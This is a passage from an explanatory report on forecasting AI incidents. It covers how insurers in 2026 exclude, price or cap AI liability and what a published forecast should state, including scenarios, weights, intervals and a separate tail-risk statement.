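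Adding the 19% factor to every scenario in the worked projection would widen the middle scenario's interval from 3,180–7,240 to roughly 2,900–8,000. The pooled interval would widen only slightly, from 1,410–14,200 to about 1,330–14,800, and part of that increase may be double counting, since the scenarios already represent large changes in conditions. A margin is most useful when a forecaster publishes a single scenario. It cannot account for the million-person event, because no plausible factor would raise 14,200 to a million.

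### How insurers treat AI liability in 2026

Insurers have money at stake in the same problem, and many in the United States are choosing not to cover the risk. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that they were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling cyber insurance separately.

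Lyons uses the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line to explain why insurers find AI hard to price. The system could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Insurers also have little loss history to model. They lack both the weights and the tail used in the worked projection.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

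| Form | What it excludes when it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The wording applies to any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. The insurer W.R. Berkley goes further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to identify AI content from a third party.

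By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. A filing can apply to many policies or few, so this number doesn't show what share of businesses has lost cover. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

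Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all. But businesses may be unable to find the excluded cover elsewhere. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no replacement cover from insurers with ordinary state licences. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy measures to build up an AI insurance market in the United States.

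Some insurers are pulling back from covering AI, but Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some US insurers may also prefer to charge for the risk, partly because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive.

Specialist AI liability cover is also available, up to a limit. Armilla AI (2026), which sells policies backed by Lloyd's, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January. Reinsurance News describes a scheme that keeps Armilla's AI cover separate from $10 million of cyber cover, so that AI losses can't use up the cyber limit.

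If an insurer in the worked example capped its coverage at 20,000 harmed people, it would expect to pay for about 6,100 people instead of 44,900. It would hardly need to know whether the rare event harms a million people or ten million. Someone else would bear the cost of harm above the cap.

An insurer that caps each client's payout can still face a large total loss when many clients depend on the same model. If a thousand policies each paid the full $25 million, the insurer would lose $25 billion. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that the broker Aon has warned of such a loss because failures at major technology providers could affect many policyholders at once.

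Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that there may be no single insurer with enough capacity. Sellers also reports that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much more ordinary loss.

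Insurance exclusions and the risks listed in share offerings do not give a forecaster a probability. An exclusion shows that an insurer would rather not cover a risk at the premiums it can charge, perhaps because losses are likely or because nobody can estimate them. Companies also have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a share offering.

As more policies exclude AI, paid claims could fall while harm rises, which would make insurance claims a misleading measure of AI harm. Claims on policies that explicitly cover AI would make a cleaner series, but it would start in the mid-2020s with the few businesses that chose to buy such policies.

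### What a published forecast should state

A reader should be able to see which parts of a forecast come from data and which from judgement, and to replace the judgements with their own. For the worked projection, that takes six statements:

| Item | In the worked projection |
|---|---|
| Unit | Incidents dated 2027 to 2030 in the AI Incident Database, as counted at the end of 2031 |
| Scenarios | Levelling off, continued growth, surge |
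| Weights | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, chosen for illustration |
| Interval for each scenario (90%) | 1,190 to 2,720; 3,180 to 7,240; 7,950 to 18,100 |
| Pooled interval (90%) | 1,410 to 14,200; the upper limit falls to 8,080 if the surge has a weight of 0.04 |
| Separate tail statement | The intervals count incidents, not people. An event harming a million people has an assumed 1% yearly chance, or 3.9% over the period, and no data support that figure |

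Editors keep adding old incidents, so the unit must specify the date of the count. Otherwise, a forecaster could choose whichever later count best fitted the forecast.

The scenarios in this example are too vague to publish. "Surge" describes the result, so readers could tell whether it had occurred only by looking at the total. A proper scenario would describe conditions that people can observe separately from the total, such as how many companies let AI agents make payments, or whether a law requires public incident reports. Readers could then follow those conditions from 2027 and adjust the scenarios' weights before the total is known.

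The forecaster should name the people who chose the weights and give their reasons. If those people disagree, the forecaster should publish the pooled interval under each set of weights, since an average would hide differences as large as the one between 6,110 and 16,000.

The tail statement should give the size of the event, its assumed chance, and the mean with and without it. For people harmed, the mean is 44,900 with the event and 5,510 without it. A hospital planning staffing for an ordinary year can reasonably use the interval, but a government deciding how much to spend on disaster prevention needs the larger mean and the assumption behind it.
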